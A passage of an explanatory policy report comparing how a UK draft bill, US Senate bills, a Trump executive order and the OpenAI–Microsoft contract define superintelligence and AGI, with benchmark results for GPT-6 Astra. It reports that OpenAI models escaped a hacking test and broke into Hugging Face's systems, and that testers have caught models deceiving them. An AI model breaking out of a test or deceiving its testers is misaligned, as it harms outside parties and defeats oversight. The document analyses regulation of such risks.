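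The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could appoint another public authority to help. Sobel's earlier outline, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), envisaged a role for the AI Security Institute. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch. If a precursor capability approached a level that put national security at material risk, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

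ControlAI's bill includes no list of permitted AI. People could go on using today's models, unless the Home Secretary ordered otherwise, and could train new ones that do not become materially better at any of the four capabilities. Predicting protein shapes with a system like AlphaFold would be legal. Using AI in AI research would also be legal, as long as a person approved the objectives and methods before each important stage. The ban has no time limit, unlike the 2024 plan, and no conditions for lifting it, unlike the petition, so a later parliament would have to repeal it to end it.

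### How the bill would treat OpenAI's hacking agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists this among the incidents that preceded the bill. Suppose OpenAI had trained and tested those models in London while ControlAI's draft bill was in force.

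The models were probably not superintelligences. Hugging Face is a company, not one of the four authorities, and breaking into it does not show that the models could have disabled the intelligence services. A prosecutor would have to prove that they could, presumably with the services' help.

However, the models clearly had the cyberattack capability, since they broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. The case would depend on how they acquired it. If OpenAI had rewarded successful break-ins during training to make the models better hackers, it would have committed the main offence, even if it only wanted them to find weaknesses so that others could repair them. If it had trained them to write software and they had become better hackers as a side effect, the charge would be recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence,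 because the training had improved a precursor capability. The prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI had ignored this risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers such as OpenAI, including filtering the training data and avoiding rewards for dangerous behaviour. A developer that failed to follow them would be presumed reckless. One that followed them and reported the break-in promptly might get some protection, because the Home Secretary would also have to set up a scheme to stop fear of prosecution from deterring accident reports.

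The bill would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain, so it would most affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. OpenAI would commit no offence under the bill if it did all the work in California.

### What happened in September 2026

ControlAI published the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion for that afternoon.

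The government refused to support the bill the same day, saying that a ban was not the "right approach". But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government declined. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 names on the campaign statement, because its signatories endorsed the bill itself.

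As of early October 2026, the bill is due to have its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on 13 November.

### Objections and ControlAI's replies

The list of precursor capabilities covers a good deal of ordinary business. Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test for AI, turning $100,000 into $1 million, closely resembles the money-making capability on the list. An engineer in London who trained an agent to do better on that test could face life imprisonment, even if the agent could do nothing else. A security company that trained an AI to break into banks' networks with the banks' permission would be in the same position, because the draft's criterion is whether the system *could* break in without permission.

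The bill also affects general-purpose models, because skill at programming carries over to hacking. The Home Secretary's precautions would have to address this overlap. A developer might then have to limit a model's programming ability to keep it from getting better at hacking, even though programming is one of the main reasons companies buy these models.

ControlAI calls its proposal "surgical". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti insists that the aim is not to restrict AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. The draft offers some protection against excessive rules by requiring the Home Secretary, before prescribing precautions, to explain to Parliament which threats they address and why they go no further than necessary. But this applies only to the precautions, and deliberately improving a precursor capability would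 be a crime however weak the system was. The draft would also bind the government, so the Ministry of Defence could not train an AI to design improved armed drones on its own, which is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance about defence.

ControlAI could defend the bill's breadth the way MIRI defends its low compute limit. Nobody knows which combination of skills would let a system overpower a state, so a law that waited for advanced skills might come too late. That uncertainty justifies some margin of safety, but it doesn't justify treating a small improvement to a weak trading agent like an attempt to build a superintelligence. The bill already sets a capability threshold for emergency orders, and the drafters could set a similar one for the crime of deliberate improvement.

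The bill's breadth also weakens the national-security argument. If the bill restricted only systems that could overpower the state, someone who considered superintelligence impossible could vote for it and give up almost nothing. Because it also covers precursors, that person would be giving up real products to prevent something they don't expect to happen. Parliament can avoid deciding what intelligence is, but it still has to judge the likelihood of a system that could overpower the state.

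Another objection is that development would move abroad. In the January debate Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first than about Western countries doing so. He argued that it would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would restrict only Britain. He overstated how easy it would be, because training the most powerful models still requires enormous data centres, which al-Qaeda does not have. His objection also applies more to Sobel's bill than to Lord Hunt's proposal for an international moratorium. A more realistic worry is that Google could move research from London to California, which would leave the worldwide danger about the same and give Britain less influence over it.

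In Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, Miotti concedes that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence built elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the ban as a first step towards such an agreement. It would legally require the government to seek one, to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and to report to Parliament every year. ControlAI is also promoting a ban in Washington. Miotti argues that countries with a ban should make bilateral agreements and deter others from building superintelligence.

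A duty to seek a treaty doesn't guarantee that other countries will agree to one. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative who thought a moratorium highly desirable, saw no chance of American cooperation while Donald Trump is president. Lord Clement-Jones was more hopeful and cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He claimed that every country had signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. Agreement was also easier because manufacturers could replace the banned gases. ControlAI might say that specialised AI could similarly replace superintelligence, but that again depends on how much of the same benefit it can provide.

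The bill will probably fail. Pinsent Masons note that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. Sobel wrote in July 2026 that he expected it to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Ministers say they are exploring narrower security measures, which would be a partial success for him, but the government has not said what these are or whether they would restrict how companies develop AI.

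## Superintelligence in United States bills

Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence. One, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government study whether superintelligence is coming. The other, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would ban it permanently and make building it punishable by prison. The first bill defines the term in more detail, although a detailed definition matters more in the second because of its criminal penalties.

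### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. A system counts as superintelligence under the bill only if it has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of these traits:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
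- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The word "match" brings AGI into S. 2938's definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call a machine AGI if it equals people at most cognitive tasks, and the bill does not require a superintelligence to be smarter than anyone. A superintelligence under the bill differs from other AGIs because it can work alone and might rewrite itself. This definition is close to Aguirre's "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", with self-modification in place of expert-level ability. The bill does not use the term AGI, but Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI bill includes it among ten defined terms, according to the section-by-section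 summary in Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

The clause on self-modification includes the words "potentially", "plausibly" and "can easily be modified", so a system that cannot change itself today could still qualify if somebody could easily give it an ability that might let it escape control. The clause ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which could be a further condition or just the drafters' opinion of any system that can rewrite itself.

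Including systems that someone could easily modify makes sense, because otherwise a developer could sell a dangerous system with one function switched off and leave customers to switch it on. But the definition doesn't specify who would do the modifying, or how much skill and money a modification can require and still count as easy. In an afternoon, a competent programmer can connect a chatbot to software that carries out its commands. Retraining a large model might take weeks and thousands of chips, which OpenAI could easily manage but most of its customers could not.

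The duties in S. 2938 follow from a compute threshold and depend very little on how the bill defines superintelligence. Developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

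To advise Congress, the department would assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human control, and develop options for preventing or managing either outcome, "including potential nationalization". It would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

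Loose definitions do little harm in a programme like this, which gathers evidence. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so it would cover a chatbot that answered in English when asked for French. Researchers would rather record too many odd events than too few, and Congress can ignore the trivial ones.

The compute threshold is more of a problem because it is hard to change. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new one, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution before it takes effect. If efficiency improves threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start of the seven-year programme would take only about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> by its end. The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold, since they keep using more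 compute. But a smaller developer could build a model as capable as those that worried Congress in the first year, and would not have to tell anyone.

MIRI's draft treaty would stop training at a hundredth of this threshold, but MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written in a personal capacity, still calls the bill "an exciting step". The post acknowledges that the bill would not prevent superintelligence by itself, but values it for providing the government with staff who can assess AI and for setting a precedent for mandatory testing. The author also likes that nationalisation is being considered.

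The post criticizes the bill for not requiring the plan for permanent oversight to cover superintelligence built abroad, and for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they start training a model or using it internally. The second criticism is mostly right. The bill counts anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, so the department could perhaps ask questions early, but it would first have to find out about the run. The disclosure gap has mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

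### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either an ability test, based on a comparison with people, or a danger test, based on whether the system could overpower humanity.

The sponsors have worded the ability test in several ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. But a press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders also wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent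 AI* (2026).

The sponsors had dropped "match" by the time they introduced the bill. Their new press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text in nearly the same terms. The table compares these versions with S. 2938.

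| | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | Sanders-Casar bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a system must meet | all | either | either |
| Level of ability | matches or exceeds humans | matches or exceeds humans | exceeds humans |
| Range of ability | most domains or tasks | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | most domains or tasks |
| Long autonomous operation | required | not required | not required |
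| Self-modification | required, at least as a possibility | not required | not required |
| Danger | might escape human control | could disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government |
| "Easily be modified" | included | included, for the ability test | not in the press release |

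Nearly all the changes make the ban narrower. A system that equalled people in twenty professions would meet the summary's ability test, because twenty professions are a broad range, but it might not equal them in "most" human cognitive work. Dropping "undermining" narrows the ban further, since a program that spread rumours about an election could arguably undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it. The phrase "easily be modified" may also have been dropped, although a one-sentence description in a press release could omit a clause that the bill keeps.

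The summary's wording could have banned products already on sale. On the day the summary appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, and AGI means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, Astra also met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence.

Removing "match" would keep AGI out of the ban only if "human" performance means expert performance. The average adult cannot draft a contract or debug a database, so a system that equals professionals at these jobs exceeds the average adult. If a court used the average adult as the standard, the ban would still cover AGI. Sanders's phrase "smarter than any human" would remove the ambiguity, but the sponsors did not use it in their later press release.

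The danger test resembles the definitions in MIRI's treaty and the British bill. The test would cover a narrow system that could design lethal viruses but do little else. Such a system would not meet the definition in S. 2938, which requires broad ability, but the Energy Department would still test it for weapons risks if its training had used enough compute.

Sanders and Casar's bill attaches much heavier consequences to the term "superintelligence" than Hawley and Blumenthal's does. It would ban developing or deploying a superintelligence, and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as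 forced dissolution that permanently ends their business.

The provision on destroying superintelligence makes more sense under the ability test than under the danger test. Officials could delete a system that was merely better than people at most office work, but they might be unable to delete one that could overthrow the government.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and ten times MIRI's limit. GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in 2023, so the pause would stop nearly every new model from the leading companies. Casar emphasises that the pause would not stop all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold is evidence for his view, because it needed far less computation than GPT-4.

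The pause would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Full staffing is a strange condition because large government departments always have vacancies, so taken literally, it might never be met. A president who supported the pause could also prolong it by leaving posts empty.

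Like the British bill, this one restricts precursor capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Yet the sponsors' longer summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, according to Stan. Their press release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A ban on every system that can deceive people would be far stricter than monitoring for deception, and it would affect existing chatbots, since testers have already caught models deceiving them.

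### One system under both bills

Suppose a company builds a system that does the work of accountants, lawyers, engineers and programmers as well as experienced professionals do. It can manage a project for weeks without help. It cannot alter itself, because the company fixed its weights after training and runs it on servers where it has no access to its own files. Training it took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

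The system clearly has the autonomy that S. 2938 requires. It probably also matches people across most cognitive tasks, although its developer could argue that a system with fixed weights doesn't learn as people do. It does not modify itself, but it programs as well as experienced engineers, so it may be able to write code for training an improved version. If it lacks only the access to do this, an administrator could change the permissions in minutes, and the system would count as one that someone can "easily" modify. If it lacks the skill to improve AI models, adding that skill would take more work, and the system would probably not be a superintelligence.

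Either way, the company would have no obligations to the Energy Department, because the training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department might never learn that the system exists, even if it fully met the bill's definition of superintelligence.

The first Sanders-Casar summary would have banned the system whether or not it could alter itself, because matching people across a broad range of tasks was enough. Under the later wording, whether the system is banned depends on which people a court compares it with, since it exceeds the average adult at accountancy and law but only equals accountants and lawyers. Even if the court compared it with those professionals, a prosecutor could argue that it exceeds an accountant's performance by finishing a week's work in an hour, because speed is part of performance. The danger test is less likely to apply, unless thousands of copies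 working together could do what a single copy cannot.

If the court decided that the system was not a superintelligence, the company would still have to stop developing it during the pause, because the system used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The definition therefore determines whether the company has to wait for a charter or destroy its product and close down.

### Why a criminal ban needs more precision

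If the Energy Department wrongly called this system a superintelligence in a report, the company could object and the department could correct the next edition. The same mistake in a criminal trial could put an engineer in prison. That risk would also discourage developers from working on lawful AI systems that a court might later classify as superintelligence.

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives the authorities too much freedom to choose whom to punish. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and decide how much risk was serious. The danger test in the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar weakness,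 because a court would have to imagine an attack on humanity and decide whether the system could carry it out.

The ability test is easier to defend because experts could examine the system itself, and the Court in *Johnson* did not object to judging the risks of what someone has actually done. But the experts would first have to agree on how to count domains. A system that beats people in six of ten broad fields of human thinking exceeds them in most, but it might beat them in only forty of the hundred specialities within those fields.

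Courts sometimes make vague criminal laws workable. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes contracts "in restraint of trade" a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and judges have worked out what the phrase means over more than a century. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for plain offences such as price-fixing. Courts have no earlier cases on superintelligence to learn from, and the sponsors want the ban to work before the first one could arise.

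It would help to require proof that developers knew what their system could do. The one-page summary mentions no such requirement. Developers also often discover a model's abilities only after training it, a problem the British draft addresses by making recklessness an offence. Another remedy would be to let a company ask the department for a binding ruling before training begins, but the department would have to predict the abilities of a system that does not yet exist.

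During the pause, the compute threshold would mean that courts could avoid most of these questions. A prosecutor could show that a company had developed a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations without having to prove that it was superintelligent. The definition would matter more once the department granted charters, but by then the department could have published rules on which tests to use and which people to compare with. This is the best defence of the bill's broad wording, but it holds only if the department has the authority to write such rules and developers can rely on them in court.

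The sponsors compare the prison sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison may justify 20 years if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. It does not help define superintelligence, because people rarely disagree about whether something is a nuclear weapon.

### The sponsors' reasons and their opponents

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that because AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", Congress should have test results before it decides how to regulate. Sceptics can accept this argument without believing that superintelligence is near, or even possible, which makes the bill easier for them to support.

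Sanders argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. Roll Call reports that he fears an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democracy and the financial system. AI could cause such harm without being superintelligent, so these risks are better reasons for the pause and the limits on dangerous capabilities than for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

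Casar focuses more on what the bill would ban, which he describes in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* as AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. He also says AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and objects that companies now limit themselves according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry is allowed to do.

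Some employees of the companies agree with the sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". The bill goes further and would make the ban permanent, with no conditions for lifting it.

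The most common objection is that China would continue while America stopped. People in the technology industry have told Casar that they oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Donald Trump said at the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that America could do something similar. The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls.

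Reagan's example supports negotiation better than it supports pausing first. The United States was deploying new missiles in Europe in the years before the 1987 treaty that removed them, whereas Sanders would stop American development before any talks had succeeded. Sanders could answer that a race to build something nobody can control is not worth winning. That answer is persuasive if superintelligence would be uncontrollable for everyone, but weaker for advanced AI short of superintelligence, which the pause also covers and which could give China a real military advantage.

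Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the ban. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, which suggests that he prioritizes an agreement with China. Sanders dismissed the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". This is a fair statement of his priorities, but it doesn't answer people who accept the danger and question the ban.

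The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had no number when its sponsors introduced it on 23 September. The sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority if the party wins both chambers in November's elections. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced in 2025 and has not become law. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

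### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Trump has meanwhile given "superintelligence" another meaning. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order making the change, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

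The order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that existing law defines as artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Spam filters and navigation apps therefore count as Super Intelligence. If Congress passed S. 2938 while the order was in force, the Energy Department might have to report on whether systems already called "Super Intelligence" under the order were about to become "artificial superintelligence".

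On the day of the order, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord sets out safeguards for frontier AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in outside auditors and report to an independent committee of the board. None of these promises depends on whether a model is an AGI or a superintelligence. The official definition of superintelligence comes from the order. The accord is voluntary and specifies no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

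The new usage has already caused confusion. Trump told the United Nations that America would "encourage" superintelligence, and Casar replied that the president wanted to encourage something that could kill countless people. Trump seems to have meant AI in general, so Casar was attacking a position Trump may not hold. Casar's broader complaint is still fair, because Trump also said he would not rein in the technology.

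The order cannot change a statute, so both bills could keep their own definitions. But it requires Trump's science adviser to send him a draft legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by 28 November 2026. The draft must be based on abilities that the order attributes to today's leading systems, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking "new forms of creativity". If Congress adopted such a definition, the term in federal law would cover products that companies already sell, and anyone proposing to ban superintelligence would have to explain that they were using the word differently.

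## OpenAI, Microsoft and the claim that AGI has arrived

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, a test that no law yet uses. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, on the understanding that it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to define when OpenAI would have achieved AGI.

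Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a "highly autonomous" system that does better than people at most "economically valuable work". OpenAI doesn't specify whether "work" includes physical jobs such as nursing and building. It is also unclear how to measure value. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, for example, bookkeeping would become a smaller part of economically valuable work. The AI would then outperform humans at a smaller share of that work, which would put it further from meeting the definition.

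Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder presents this as an extra condition on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. The use of profit rather than revenue matters because OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

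A court could easily check past profits, but the reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate them, so the companies could still have argued about forecasts. Profit is also a poor guide to intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. An AI that matched every professional might earn very little if competitors sold equally capable systems at cost. The condition made sense in the contract, presumably because it let investors collect their returns before Microsoft lost its rights, but it would be unsuitable for a safety law.

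### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Originally, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and it had a reason to decide early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced then (OpenAI, 2025) with those it announced in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

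| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | until AGI | ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |

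The panel removed OpenAI's conflict of interest but left the definition of AGI ambiguous. OpenAI's announcement did not name the members or the test they would apply, and in February 2026 the companies confirmed that their contractual definition had not changed. One provision relied on training compute instead. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft had to keep its models within compute thresholds set well above the compute used to train the largest systems of the time.

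Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from the April wording that the AGI clause is gone. They are clearly right about the payments, and exclusivity has ended altogether. Their conclusion is less certain for the research methods, because the April announcement does not mention them and the contract is not public. An AGI condition could therefore still apply to those methods until 2030, though much less money would depend on it.

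### Who called GPT-6 Astra AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause apparently ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". According to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

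Brockman's main evidence, apart from a puzzle benchmark, was that Astra can operate a computer by itself, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress towards the autonomy described in OpenAI's charter. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, so it is hard to argue that it outperforms people at *most* valuable work. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved at long office projects but worsened, by a similar margin, at a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

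Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious than Brockman and wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He had made the same claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang accepted that test but conceded that the business might soon collapse, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. In September he gave no definition. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, so Huang was also praising his company's product. On the day of his post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

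Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with the description but told Information Age that the term still matters to OpenAI because the company has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

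Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into a simple, unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in few moves. People can solve all the games.

Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. The first set-up is a little like making a chess player leave the room after every move and return with only a notepad. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores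 for each setting of how much the model reasons before acting. These are four of the six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

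OpenAI had been making the case for this set-up since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The adapter uses features that any developer can call, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rivals. Other companies can build their own, and The Next Web reports that with one from Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

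Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing it with other models. Some news reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement. A regulator who wants to know what Astra can do in practice should care more about the 99.9%, because customers will use the model with its memory switched on.

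ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but despite both scores it said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part on these games, using fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels at its maximum setting with the adapter. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

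### Gary Marcus's objections

Marcus, the psychologist who once proposed the unfamiliar kitchen as a test, has been one of the most persistent critics of claims about AGI. In his first reaction to Astra, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it impressive and welcomed the compact symbolic models of each game that it wrote for itself, an approach he had advocated for years. But he wanted to know how robust the ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had been able to try it before release and sceptics had not.

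He was much harsher about Huang, who he said had given "no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes his view that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria on a list that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote for a bet about AI's progress. The criteria include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

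Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents these as things a well-educated adult can do. That is true of the film and the video game, but hardly any educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The consultancy Forrester makes a similar objection in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accusing Marcus of moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. The criticism is fair, but Forrester's own standard is very low. Its "competent AGI" has to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which requires little generality.

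### A percentage score for AGI

Marcus had also helped write a more systematic definition. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with a large group of co-authors in October 2025, describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who both signed the superintelligence petition that month.

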